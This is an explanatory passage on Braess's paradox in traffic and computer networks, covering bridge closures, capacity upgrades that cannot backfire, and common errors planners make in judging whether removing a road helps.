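Timed closures work best when busy hours are predictable and long enough for traffic to settle. A constant bridge toll of 0.5 needs no timetable and keeps the bridge empty when demand is above 1. But at quiet times, when demand is below 0.5, everyone still takes the zigzag path and pays a toll that does nothing to improve traffic.

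### Objections to closing the bridge

The bridge may be useful when there is a problem elsewhere in the network. If an accident blocks link 2 at a demand of 0.75, every trip takes 1.75 with the bridge closed but 1.5 with it open. This is a reason to close the bridge with a barrier that staff can open, rather than demolish it. A barrier also lets the planner reverse the decision if demand changes or the forecast was wrong.

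People travelling between other places may rely on the bridge too, and closing it could lengthen their trips by more than it shortens those from o to d. In a large network, finding the best set of closures is a hard computing problem. Moreira and Zverovich mention a 2019 method by Bagloee and co-authors for detecting the paradox and judging whether a proposed no-car zone would help. A no-car zone may be worth having for cleaner air or safer streets even if it saves no time.

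### Adding capacity where it cannot backfire

Altman, Kamble and Kameda warn in *A Braess Type Paradox in Power Control Over Interference Channels* that widening the worst bottleneck, as planners often do, can increase everyone's delay when users choose their own routes. For computer networks, Korilis, Lazar and Orda (1999) give a safer rule in *Avoiding the Braess paradox in non-cooperative networks*, which is to add capacity across the whole network or on direct connections between origin and destination.

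To see how the rule works, suppose the bridge in the unit example is narrow and takes twice its traffic to cross. At a demand of 1, a planner could make any of these changes:

| Change | Travel time for every trip |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6 |
| Widen the bridge until it takes no time | 2 |
| Build a direct road from o to d that takes 1.5 + x | 1.57 |
| Add 25 percent to the capacity of every link | 1.52 |
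| Close the bridge | 1.5 |

A direct road from the origin to the destination cannot slow anyone because it only takes traffic away from the old network. When a network has one origin and one destination, trips never take longer as total demand falls.

If every link's capacity increases by 25 percent, each link can carry 25 percent more traffic at the same travel time. Travel times are then what they would be on the old roads with four fifths of the demand, so no trip gets longer.

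In this example, closing the bridge saves more time than either safe upgrade and probably costs much less. The rule ensures that new capacity does no harm, but it does not remove an existing harmful link.

The argument for a direct road can fail when travellers have different origins and destinations. In the three-town example by Fujishige and colleagues, a new railway took one group off the roads and total travel time doubled. Increasing every road's capacity by the same proportion is safer. It can lengthen some trips, but it never raises the average travel time if each road's travel time depends only on its own traffic.

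A further difficulty in computer networks is that one user may control a large share of the traffic. *Avoiding paradoxes in multi-agent competitive routing* (Pourtallier, El Azouzi and Altman, 2003) gives conditions under which delays in such networks rise with total demand, and guidelines for upgrading them.

### Errors that lead to the wrong decision

A survey taken only in the rush hour can make a useful bridge look harmful, and one taken only at night can do the reverse. A planner should also check future demand, since drivers may return to a road they had abandoned.

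If closing a bridge shortens trips, more people will travel, so a planner who assumes fixed demand will overestimate the time saved. In Levinson's main example, trips take 80 minutes with the bridge open. Closing it would save 11.7 minutes if demand were fixed, but saves 9.9 minutes once the extra travel is included. The closure is still worthwhile, and the people who start travelling also benefit.

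Predictions about closing the bridge can be wrong if they use travel times from the wrong range of traffic. In the unit example at a demand of 1, links 2 and 4 are empty while the bridge is open, so traffic counts cannot show how long they would take with half the drivers on each. A planner who assumes they would still take 1 expects closing the bridge to cut travel time from 2 to 1.5. If they take 1 + 2x instead, closing the bridge raises travel time to 2.5.

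An affine cost function also sets no upper limit on traffic. Moreira and Zverovich describe a "capacity paradox" that Yang and Bell found in 1998, in which a new link reduces the largest demand a network can serve. For example, suppose links 1 and 5 in the unit example can each carry at most 0.8. The network can serve a demand of 1.6 with the bridge closed, but only 0.8 with it open, because everyone then uses both links.

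A simulation that follows individual vehicles can help check such cases. *The Braess Paradox in Dynamic Traffic* (2022) reports such a simulation for a small grid of streets. An added path never increased the flow of vehicles out of the network, and reduced it by up to 7.4 percent when the path was especially attractive. Average travel time rose in every scenario tested.

Trips can slow down after a road opens because demand has grown, not because of the paradox. Suppose demand in the unit example grows from 0.4 to 0.65 while the bridge is being built. Trips took 1.2 before the work and take 1.3 after the bridge opens. At the new demand they would take 1.325 without the bridge, so closing it would lengthen every trip.

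The right comparison is between traffic with the bridge open and traffic with it closed at the same time, not between traffic before and after it was built or closed. A page by Nagurney and Nagurney on the Virtual Center for Supernetworks site presents the closures in Stuttgart and on 42nd Street as "real-life examples" of the paradox, although traffic may have improved for other reasons in both cases. A planner who copied either closure on this evidence could remove a road that saves time.
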